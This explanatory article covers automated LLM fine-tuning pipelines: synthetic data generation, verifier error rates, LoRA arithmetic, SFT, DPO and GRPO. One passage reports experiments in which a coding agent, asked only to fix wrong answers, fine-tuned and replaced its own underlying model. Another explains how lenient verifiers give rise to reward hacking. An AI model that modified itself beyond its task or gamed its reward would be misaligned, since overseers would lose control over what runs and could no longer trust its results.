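# Automated pipelines that make training data, fine-tune adapters and deploy them to LLM agents

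## What is an automated fine-tuning pipeline?

An automated fine-tuning pipeline is software that retrains a language model and puts the new version into use without a person carrying out the steps in between. It gathers or writes training examples, trains the model on them, tests the result and, if it passes, serves it to users. When the model drives an agent, the agent's skills can change from one day to the next without an engineer working on it. Companies ran similar pipelines for years on models that rank apps or predict which customers will leave before using them with language models. Adapters, which are small add-ons that store the result of training in a separate file, have made these pipelines much cheaper to run for language models.

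### The terms

The behaviour of a large language model (LLM) depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools and reading the results. For example, when a customer asks a shop's agent where a parcel is, the agent looks up the order, reads the tracking number, queries the carrier's system and writes a reply. The full record of that run, including the request, every step and tool result, and the reply, is called a trajectory. Trajectories can also be used for training, since a successful one shows the model what to do next time. Some definitions of an agent put more emphasis on independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both specify that an agent works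 "with little to no human oversight".

A pipeline starts with a base model that a developer has already trained at great expense. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so it produces a second complete model. An adapter is a small set of added weights that software can load and remove separately. Training an adapter changes only those weights and leaves the base model fixed. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores a weight change as the product of two thin matrices.

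Adapters take up much less storage than full copies of a model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. A full fine-tuned copy took up 350 gigabytes, and one of their adapters took up 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes with adapters, including the base model, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies. Keeping every old version therefore takes little storage, even for a loop that may produce a new one every day, and a rollback, the return to an earlier version, can be as simple as loading a different small file.

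Wang (2026), in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*, points out that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool. Engineers can keep such lessons in the agent's written instructions or memory, where people can read them. A fine-tuning pipeline instead puts them into the model's weights, which people can't read in the same way.

### The six stages of the loop

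Google Cloud's *MLOps* is a guide to running machine learning systems in production. Google Cloud wrote it mainly for predictive models, but its steps apply to language models with little change. In its baseline process, data scientists do every step by hand and release a new version only a couple of times a year. Automation turns this process into a loop of six stages: trigger, data creation, training, testing, deployment and monitoring.

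In the manual process, a person notices that the model has become stale and decides to retrain it. Google Cloud lists five possible triggers for retraining: a manual request, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a measured fall in performance, and a marked change in the kind of data coming in. All but the manual request can start retraining without a person, although someone still has to choose the interval or threshold beforehand.

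The pipeline then needs examples. People used to write them, or collect and clean them, and the cleaning was slow. *LLM-AutoDP* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine of looking through the data, adjusting the processing rules and trying again. In an automated pipeline, a teacher model (one whose outputs serve as training examples for another model) can write the examples, or software can pick out good trajectories from the agent's own past runs. When a model writes the examples, it usually generates raw ones from a small seed set, and software then filters and scores them, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *LLM-AutoDP* also automates the choice of cleaning rules. An LLM agent proposes a set of rules, and the system applies them to the raw data, fine-tunes a model on what is left and tests that model to evaluate the rules.

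In manual fine-tuning, a person chooses the base model and the settings, such as the number of passes over the data and the size of each adjustment, then launches the job and watches for problems. The simplest way to automate this work is to use the same recipe for every job. A more ambitious way is to have an agent pick new settings each time.

A program can run the new model on examples held back from training and compare its score with that of the model in service, as data scientists used to do themselves. Google Cloud recommends comparing the models on separate segments of the data as well as overall, because a better average can hide a region or customer group for which the model got worse. The release check is the set of tests that a new version must pass before it serves users. It is probably the hardest stage to automate when the model drives an agent. Software can compare a forecast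 of which customers will leave with the list of those who left, but an agent's run may contain dozens of searches, edits and messages, and the verifier (the program or model that checks whether an output is correct) may have no single right answer to compare it with.

To deploy a model, data scientists used to hand it to a separate team of engineers, who installed it on the company's servers. An automated pipeline installs the new version itself. It may send that version a small share of the traffic first, which is called a canary deployment, so that a fault affects few users. With an adapter, the pipeline only has to install a small file, because the base model is already running.

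The last stage is monitoring. In the manual process, nobody tracks the model's predictions once it is live, so a decline in performance can go unnoticed. Automated monitoring tracks performance and sends an alert or rolls back to the earlier version when performance leaves the expected range. It can also start the next round of training. People still handle some problems. In Google Cloud's automated design, for example, the pipeline stops when incoming data no longer has the expected format, so that the data science team can investigate.

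### A small example from start to finish

*Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026) describes a library of about 30 LoRA adapters, each for a different subject. A base model picks the adapter that suits a question. Shekar and Krishnan also built a tool that adds adapters to the library on demand, and they give one worked example, an adapter for electrical drawings.

The run began with 66 web addresses. Software fetched the pages and cut their text into 100 chunks. A locally hosted language model then wrote 302 question-and-answer pairs from the chunks. Training took 200 steps, each of which slightly adjusted the adapter's weights after a handful of examples. Finally, the software linked the finished adapter into the library's folder, making it available to the base model. The run took about 21 minutes on a single L40S, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 48 gigabytes of memory.

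Of the six stages, the example covers making data, training and deployment. A request from outside the system triggered the run, because Shekar and Krishnan leave letting an agent call the tool to future work. They describe no monitoring of the new adapter and report no test score for it. The 21-minute run produced an adapter that was ready to load, but their results don't show whether it answers questions about electrical drawings better than the base model or is good enough to release.

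The missing test matters because a new adapter can evidently help a great deal or do serious harm, and its training time doesn't indicate which. In the same paper, Shekar and Krishnan tested nine other adapters on tasks where the base model was weak, and these raised accuracy by 4.6 to 84 percentage points. The 84-point gain was in labelling legal clauses, where the adapter had mostly learned to give the label in the required format. On a graduate-level science test for which they had trained no adapter, sending the questions to adapters cut accuracy from 33.8% to 13.1%. Most of the questions went to adapters that wrote long explanations, but the scoring program expected a single letter in a box.

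The worked example includes no check of the 302 answers against the web pages they came from, so a mistake on a page, or a misreading by the model that wrote the answers, could be trained into the adapter. The examples were question-and-answer pairs rather than trajectories, so they might teach a model facts about electrical drawings, but they don't show how to carry out a multi-step job with tools. Shekar and Krishnan leave open whether adapters made this way can match ones trained on human-curated data, and what safety properties the arrangement would need.

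### Three degrees of automation

People use the word "automated" for quite different arrangements. Two decisions separate them: whether to train at all, and how to do it.

At the lowest degree, people have made both decisions in advance, and a fixed script carries them out on a schedule or when an alarm goes off. *NNGPT* (2025) is a system in which a language model helps design other neural networks. It retrains its LoRA adapters after every 50 new training runs of those networks, makes three passes over the data each time, and publishes the result to an online repository for the next cycle to use. A script like this cannot detect that 50 was a poor choice, but anyone who reads the rule knows when the next update will come and what recipe it will follow.

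At the middle degree, people still decide that a model should be trained, but an AI agent designs and runs the job. In *AutoMem* (2026), the base model first plays 100 episodes of the computer game Crafter, 400 of MiniHack and 50 of NetHack. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then chooses which episodes to draw on, the training examples and the LoRA settings. A fixed recipe would have treated the three games alike, but here the training differed between them. The final training sets held 1,597 examples for Crafter, 444 for MiniHack and 800 for NetHack, and training made four passes over the Crafter data but only one over the NetHack data. *TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates still more of the work. Its cooperating agents analyse the requirements, search the literature and the available data, plan and run the training, and evaluate the resulting model.

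A pipeline has a human in the loop if a person must approve the plan before it runs, even if a capable agent does much of the design work. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks, in plain language, for a good set of mathematics problems to train on. The agent plans a sequence of operations to remove duplicates, filter for quality, augment the difficult problems and report statistics. Before anything runs, the user inspects the plan and can send it back with comments, such as a request to add fewer variations of the easy problems.

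At the highest degree of automation, the agent itself decides that training is needed. Shekar and Krishnan propose this as the next step for their library, where an agent would commission a new adapter whenever no existing one fits the task. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports experiments in which a coding agent, instructed only to fix an application's wrong answers, fine-tuned and replaced the model behind it.

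A pipeline's degree of automation does not determine who approves the result. An agent that plans its own training may still need a person's approval before the new model goes live, while a fixed script can release an untested model every night. A retraining loop is also not the same as recursive self-improvement, in which gains in a system make it better at producing further gains. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), existing studies show that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making new ones, but not that the improvement reliably accelerates.

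### Early history

Scheduled retraining is older than LLM agents. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes the platform that Google used for it. One of the first users was the Google Play app store, whose ranking model learned from hundreds of billions of examples and was retrained every day. To save time, each new version started with some of the previous version's weights. The platform then automatically checked the new version against a fixed threshold and the model in service. If the new version failed, the platform held it back and alerted the team. These were recommendation models, not language models, and training updated their own weights rather than adapters.

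No product team asked for the check when Google built it, and few turned it on after learning what it did, because it used extra computing resources, did nothing to improve their models and could leave them serving an old one. Baylor and colleagues report that teams became eager to have it after they ran into a production problem it could have prevented.

LoRA made language-model updates small in 2021, and a year later *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to produce the training data with little human writing. The researchers started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. GPT-3 generated new tasks in the same style, along with inputs and answers, and automatic filters removed any that were too similar to existing ones. This produced about 52,000 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% described a valid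 task but only 54% were valid in every part, mostly because the answers were wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. An OpenAI model trained with human-written data scored 40.8.

*Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) joined the stages into one system. A user described a task in ordinary language, and the system searched for existing datasets, had a larger model write more examples, chose a small model, trained and evaluated it, and could create a simple web page for using it. The system fine-tuned the small model itself instead of adding an adapter, and the resulting model did one task and was not an agent. On two of three tasks, the trained model beat gpt-3.5-turbo, the far larger model that had written the examples. It did much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo on the third, turning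 Japanese requests into code, where the generated examples were repetitive. On a reading-comprehension test, training data that cost about $5 to assemble gave almost the same accuracy as 3,000 human annotations made for the task at an estimated cost of $540, though half of the cheaper data came from an existing dataset. Partway through the process, the user still had to pick the most suitable dataset from a list of 25 and identify which columns held the inputs and the answers.

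## How is training data made when nobody writes it?

Automated pipelines get their training examples from four sources. A teacher model can write them from a description of the task. Software can turn documents into questions and answers. An agent can attempt tasks while a verifier picks out the successful runs, and a company can reuse the logs of an agent already in service. Whatever the source, many of the raw examples are wrong or repetitive, so a pipeline needs filters to remove them. How much people still need to be involved depends largely on how well those filters work.

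### Examples written by a teacher model

In *Machine Learning Without Data* (2026), Golebiowski, Gryka and colleagues describe the platform of their company, Distil Labs, so the results below are a company's tests of its own product. A customer supplies a plain-English description of the task and 10 to 50 labelled examples (inputs paired with the right outputs). A teacher model told only to write more of the same tends to produce repetitive examples, so the platform first chooses what kind of example to request.

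The platform starts with a broad assumption about how often each property, such as length, topic or difficulty, should occur. A language model then labels the customer's examples with the same properties, and the platform shifts the assumed frequencies towards those in the examples. The adjusted distribution is p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ), where θ stands for the properties and D for the customer's examples. For each new example, the platform draws properties from this distribution, turns them into an instruction ("moderate complexity") and sends it to the teacher model with the task description and a few of the customer's examples. Because the starting assumption was broad, the teacher will occasionally write a hard case even if the customer supplied none. The platform mostly varies only complexity, because varying more properties sometimes made the results worse. It aims for about 10,000 examples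 per task, which worked better than 5,000 and about as well as 15,000.

The platform then trains a LoRA adapter for a much smaller student model. A 3-billion-weight student matched or beat its 70-billion-weight teacher on 9 of 10 datasets, and a 4-billion-weight student matched or beat its 120-billion-weight teacher on 7 of 8. The smaller student's largest lead over its teacher was in tool calls for ordering pizza, where it got 70% exactly right and the teacher got 50%. When trained only on the customer's examples, the same model got 21%. The generated data helped less with sorting e-commerce texts into categories, where it added 3 points.

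Golebiowski and colleagues say a student can beat its teacher because the filters remove the teacher's mistakes and because a small model can specialize in one task. The first reason seems weaker because their filters check length, format, similarity and structure, so they would catch a malformed tool call but let through a well-formed call to the wrong tool. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected format, as with the legal-clause adapter that Shekar and Krishnan tested.

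A teacher can also aim its examples at what the student gets wrong. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models to Optimize Code Review Accuracy*, another company source, describes a loop of five steps:

1. The teacher writes an exam, with answers, based on the task and on any earlier results.
2. The student takes the exam.
3. The teacher grades it, gives the student a proficiency score from 1 to 10 and describes its weaknesses.
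4. The teacher writes new training examples for those weaknesses, and the pipeline adds them to the existing set.
5. The pipeline fine-tunes the student, for instance with LoRA.

The loop repeats until the student's performance levels off or the computing budget runs out. NVIDIA used it for code review, where the model rates each problem in a proposed change as critical, major, minor or trivial. With GPT-4 as the teacher, an adapter raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, by more than 18%, and the adapted model beat models 8 and 40 times its size. The weak point is that the student is graded against GPT-4's answers, so if GPT-4 misjudges a bug, the student loses marks for a correct answer and then trains on examples that repeat the error.

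### Documents turned into questions and answers

A company's manuals and policies contain facts that its agent should know, but they aren't written as training examples. A pipeline can cut these documents into passages and have a teacher model write questions and answers from each one, as in the electrical-drawings run. Golebiowski and colleagues either keep the passage in the example, so the model learns to answer from a document it is given, or remove it afterwards, so the model has to store the facts in its weights.

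Training on a passage alone teaches a model much less than training on the passage plus data the model generates from it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Self-Adapting Language Models* with SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. SEAL trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, then tests the updated model without showing it the passage. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on the passage and its own list.

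SEAL then used reinforcement learning to improve the lists. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five versions, and SEAL trained a separate copy of the model on each version and quizzed it. The model then learned to write more like the version that had helped most. After two such rounds, copies trained on the model's data scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% for copies trained on data from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. When the researchers trained on 200 passages together, the scores were 43.8% with the model's own data and 39.4% with GPT-4.1's.

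In a second experiment, SEAL also let the model choose its training settings. A model with one billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few worked examples. It picked the learning rate, the number of passes and which altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotated or flipped ones. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, up from 20%. The test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had selected ones that this small model could solve with the right settings, so settings designed by people reached 100%. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program that changes itself, but SEAL lets it choose only data and settings.

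Zweiger and colleagues also tested successive updates, which a pipeline in regular use would need. They gave the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one and retested it on all the earlier passages. Scores on the earlier passages declined gradually as updates accumulated but never collapsed completely. SEAL had no mechanism for protecting earlier knowledge. Each candidate update also takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, and every passage needs a set of reference questions written by a person or another model.

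### Agents attempting tasks

An agent needs trajectories to learn what to click next and when to stop and ask. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains how Microsoft collected them for a family of agents that operate a web browser.

A language model reads a summary of a website and proposes tasks that different kinds of users might want done there. A simple program discards broken proposals, and a model discards unrealistic ones. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then attempts each remaining task in a browser while another model plays the user, answering its questions and sometimes adding a request. Once the run is finished, three verifiers check whether the agent completed the task, avoided wasted steps, and asked the user before taking irreversible actions such as payments. Only runs that pass all three go into the training set.

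Letting an untested agent buy flights or send emails on real websites would be unsafe, so Microsoft had a coding agent build six imitation sites, including an email service and a calendar. People reviewed each site, typically over three to five rounds. An agent's work is also easier to check on an imitation site, because the pipeline can compare the database before and after a run, row by row. A model then judges whether the changes are the ones the task called for. On a live site, the verifier has only screenshots and the record of the agent's actions.

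By May 2026, this pipeline and its predecessor had produced about 1.57 million agent steps. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the data completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on popular websites, compared with 34.1% for Microsoft's previous agent. The two agents were built on different base models, so better data may explain only part of the gain. Awadallah and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning and don't mention an adapter.

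In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) investigated which trajectories are worth training on. They ran more than 100 experiments. Most of these changed one stage of the pipeline, generated 10,000 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on them. The researchers updated all the model's weights, so the findings may not apply exactly to adapters.

The source of the tasks mattered most. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources, and the trained model's score on 100 real software bugs ranged from 0% to 32% depending on the source. The choice of teacher mattered too. Of five teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the test tasks, but its trajectories produced the worst student. The best student came from GLM-4.7, an older and weaker open model, possibly because a small model can't imitate everything a strong one does. Microsoft barred GPT-5.4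 from certain shortcuts, such as jumping to a page through a complex web address, because its small models would have struggled to copy them.

Discarding runs of fewer than five turns raised the average score from 14.5% to 18.0%, even when both training sets contained the same amount of text. Variety became important as the dataset grew. Generating more runs of the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 32,000 and 100,000 runs. Scores rose again when the researchers had a model reword 997 of the questions into more than 21,000 variants, although rewriting tasks had not helped at 10,000 runs. Training on the final set of 100,000 runs raised the larger Qwen3-32B's average on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The best earlier model trained on open data averaged 40.9%.

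Microsoft required its runs to succeed, but Raoof and colleagues allowed failed runs and used only length in their final filter. Their results show that failed attempts by a good teacher don't ruin a training set, but they did not try filtering for success, which might have worked better.

Reinforcement learning needs a verifier because the model learns from the score it gives. The researchers used unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 10,000 trajectories and then on 5,000 tasks with reinforcement learning averaged 27.9%, about the same as one trained on 100,000 trajectories alone (27.4%). Short programming problems with automatic tests were the most useful tasks for reinforcement learning, but the same collection had ranked 85th out of 95 as a source of trajectories to imitate. A pipeline that switches training method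 may therefore need different tasks.

### Logs of real use

A deployed agent keeps producing new trajectories, which show what its users ask for. In what companies call a data flywheel, this data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use, which produces more data. NVIDIA, which sells software for building data flywheels, demonstrates the training step in its tutorial *Enhance Your AI Agent with Data Flywheels Using NVIDIA NeMo Microservices*, using ready-made data instead of logs. The tutorial trains an adapter for a very small model on about 60,000 tool calls. In a test of 50 examples, the adapter raises the share of calls with the right function name from 12% to 92%, and the share with both the right name and the right arguments from 8% to 72%.

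*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used real logs from an internal assistant open to more than 30,000 employees, with about 800 users a week. Over three months, users gave 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were thumbs-down. A thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong, so the team had to trace each complaint to a component of the system.

One of those components sends each question to a specialist module, such as those for holidays and company policies. A judge model flagged 140 of its decisions as wrong, and experts confirmed that 32 were. The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates and used 60% of the remaining 685 to train a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training raised the model's accuracy from 14% to 96%, which matched the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced, and it took less than a third as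 long to choose a module.

Another component rewords questions before searching. Someone read 250 complaints by hand, found 10 bad rewordings and picked 4. A large model expanded those 4 into 5,000 synthetic examples, and training on them raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5%. Faults in this component and the previous one together accounted for less than a tenth of the complaints. Shukla and colleagues say that reading complaints by hand is unworkable at scale, and privacy rules prevented them from storing complete questions and answers. People still did the hardest part of this flywheel, which was working out what had gone wrong.

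### Filtering

The filters that take the least compute are fixed rules. Distil Labs' platform rejects examples that are much shorter or longer than the customer's, begin with stray punctuation, or lack a required field. It also removes near-duplicates using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. An example that scores above 0.9 against anything already accepted is too similar, and one that scores below 0.1 against everything is probably off the subject. These rules are fast and predictable, but they don't test whether an answer is true.

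Running the output, where possible, is a stronger check. A pipeline can execute code against unit tests, compare a tool call with the expected one or inspect a database after the run. These checks can miss errors they weren't designed to catch. For example, code can pass every unit test and still fail on an input that no test covers.

When pipelines can't check an output by running it, they use a model as judge, which can be badly wrong. At NVIDIA, 77% of the judge's 140 flags were false alarms, according to the counts Shukla and colleagues give, although they describe the figure as the rate at which the judge detected routing errors. More careful judging takes more computation. The verifier for computer-using agents described in *VeriCUA* (2026) makes tens of model and tool calls per trajectory, about ten times as many as a simple judge, and abstains when the recording contains no evidence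 either way. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that developers commonly flag a run as failed when its score looks low, with no statistical guarantee about how often that decision will be wrong.

The remaining filter removes test questions. If a question from the release check also appears in the training data, the new version can pass from memory. A search for exact copies can miss the question, because a model may have reworded it. For the imitation websites, Awadallah and colleagues generated training and test tasks separately and removed any that overlapped in what the user wanted. The rewording experiment at NVIDIA lacked this separation, because its training and test examples all came from the same 5,000, and so from the same four failures. The rise to 77.5% is evidence that the model learned to handle variations on those four failures, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

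### How verifier errors get into the training set

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts at a task and 30% are right. If the verifier accepts all 3,000 right attempts and 5% of the 7,000 wrong ones, which is 350, the training set will contain 3,350 attempts, and about 10% of them will be wrong.

On a harder task, where only 10% of attempts are right, the same verifier accepts 1,000 right attempts and 450 wrong ones, so 31% of the training set is wrong. If 3% of attempts are right, 62% of the training set is wrong. The wrong share rises because the verifier receives more wrong attempts and fewer right ones, while its error rates stay the same. In general, the wrong share of the training set is f(1 − p) / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that are right, r is the share of right attempts that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts.

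Real verifiers also reject some good work. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three model judges with human labels on runs by web agents. Two judges came from existing benchmarks, and the researchers built the third, the Universal Verifier. The table applies the judges' error rates to the example above.

| Verifier | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected | Wrong share of training set if 30% of attempts are right | If 10% are right |
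|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 0% | 10% | 31% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 58% | 84% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 runs labelled in-house | 1% | 32% | 3% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 runs labelled by outside annotators | 8% | 31% | 21% | 51% |

The Universal Verifier rejects almost a third of the good runs. This is often acceptable in a pipeline because the agent can make more attempts, but not if the verifier mostly rejects successes on the hard tasks that the agent most needs to learn. The verifier also accepted 1% of wrong runs in one set and 8% in the other, a difference large enough to turn a fairly clean training set for hard tasks into one that is half wrong. Giving WebVoyager's older judge a stronger model, GPT-5.2, helped only partly. In the in-house set, the share of wrong runs it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but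 the share of right runs it rejected rose from 24% to 44%.

The harm wrong examples do depends on the training method. *Self-Instruct* improved GPT-3 with data in which barely half the examples were fully valid, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* used no success check. In both cases the model was imitating a large and varied collection, in which many errors probably differed from one another. Wrong examples do more harm in reinforcement learning. If the verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model is rewarded for it and produces more of the same, which is how reward hacking starts.

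### Work without a checkable answer

Even a web task can lack a clear right answer. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a table through one site, and the agent books it through another. Their outside annotators often disagreed about whether an agent had succeeded. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pairs of annotators scored between 0.53 and 0.57, and the Universal Verifier scored 0.58 against the annotators' majority verdict. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed about 17% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, because they had missed a mistake. A pipeline therefore can't treat human labels as a perfect standard for its verifier either.

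Developers usually respond by giving the judge a rubric, a list of separate things to check. Rubrics written by models often include requirements that the user never stated, and a model that sees the agent's run while writing the rubric tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. Fixing these problems accounted for roughly half of the Universal Verifier's improvement during development. Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent design a verifier from their written principles. In about a day, the agent's verifier reached about 70% of the agreement with human labels that an expert had achieved in three weeks, but the agent missed the larger design changes that had helped most. When it started from the expert's version, it found further improvements.

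Reports, advice and explanations are even harder to check, because there is no final state to inspect. NVIDIA's code-review model also had to explain its severity ratings, and GPT-4 rated those explanations as good as or better than other models'. But the model had been trained on data from GPT-4, and a model trained that way tends to write like GPT-4. The comparison therefore can't show whether its explanations were better or only more like GPT-4's own.

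## How is an adapter trained and put into a running agent?

A pipeline can train an adapter on good examples, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on tasks that a verifier scores. It then loads the adapter file alongside the base model, which can keep serving other requests during loading. With the right settings, adapters perform nearly as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on modest sets of examples. They look weaker at learning long procedures from examples, which is a problem for agents.

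### The arithmetic of an adapter

A language model is mostly made of matrices, which are large tables of weights. At each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the base model's matrix, which stays fixed, and W' is the adapted version. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, usually between 4 and 256. The constant α scales the adapter's effect, and dividing it by r keeps the early updates about the same size whatever the rank. Before training, the software fills A with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model.

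A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. Adapting four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes 16.8 million adapter weights. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter file is about 34 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. But the adapter can only change each matrix by a combination of 16 patterns, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight independently.

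Training an adapter also takes less computation and memory than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, calculates the computation saved for an N-by-N matrix. Full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how to change W. LoRA skips the last part and adds 6Nr for its own small matrices. In the example above, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. The memory saving is larger, because full fine-tuning stores several extra numbers for every weight it trains. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, while training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it.

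### Three ways to train it

All three methods change A and B in many small steps, each lowering a loss (a measure of error) or raising a score. They differ in what they measure and what data they need.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example outputs. Its loss is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the request, yₜ is the next token (a word or part of a word) in the example output, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the output before it. The loss falls as the model gives the example's tokens a higher probability. When the example is an agent's trajectory, the loss should include only the tokens that the agent wrote, as in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026). Otherwise the model also learns to make up tool results. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT on a stronger model's trajectories as the prevailing way to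 fine-tune tool-using agents.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. Each pair has one request x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the new model has to stick to the old one. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A pipeline can build pairs from a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, and it needs no verifier once it has them. If π₀ is the base model, the software can compute it by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't have to load a second model. One weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between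 the two answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. It needs tasks and a verifier but no example answers. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the verifier gives each attempt a score R. The software then computes how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

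Â = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the others score 0. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. In full, it maximizes the average over all attempts and tokens of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

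where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The clip function holds ρ within ε of 1, so a single batch of attempts can't change the model too much. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, set the upper limit at 28%, after which a further rise in a good token's probability counts for nothing.

If every attempt in a group gets the same score, Â is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. This is one reason to start with SFT and move to reinforcement learning once the model sometimes succeeds. Partial credit also helps. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* gives 0.2 for a valid format, 0.3 for the right tool and 0.5 for the right arguments. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a long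 failure gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could matter for agents. Yin and colleagues describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes this averaging.

### When does an adapter match full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each condition. In SFT on small and medium datasets, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning. They learned less well once the dataset held more information than the adapter could store. They also did worse when they covered only the attention matrices, which carry information between words, and left out the larger matrices in the rest of each layer.

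In reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information. The argument should also hold for agents that get a single score at the end of each run, although these experiments did not test agents.

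Yin and colleagues got a less favourable result for LoRA, also in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their base model averaged 40.5%, compared with 42.5% after LoRA and 44.9% after full fine-tuning. The comparison may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it used the same learning rate for every method. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weight change separately, reached 46.6% at the same rate as the other methods.

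Other comparisons mostly find small gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison across more than 100 tasks in which LoRA scored about 2 points lower on average. In *SRPO* (2026), where a model learns from its own attempts and its reflections on them, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition and used 34% as much GPU memory.

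Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They wrote flowcharts for three customer-service jobs, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate conversations that followed them, and trained small models on the conversations by SFT. They never gave the models the flowcharts. Claude then played the customer in 200 new conversations per model and graded how well each model followed the procedure, from 1 to 5.

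| Job | Steps in the flowchart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (3-billion-weight model) | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom support (8-billion-weight model) | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
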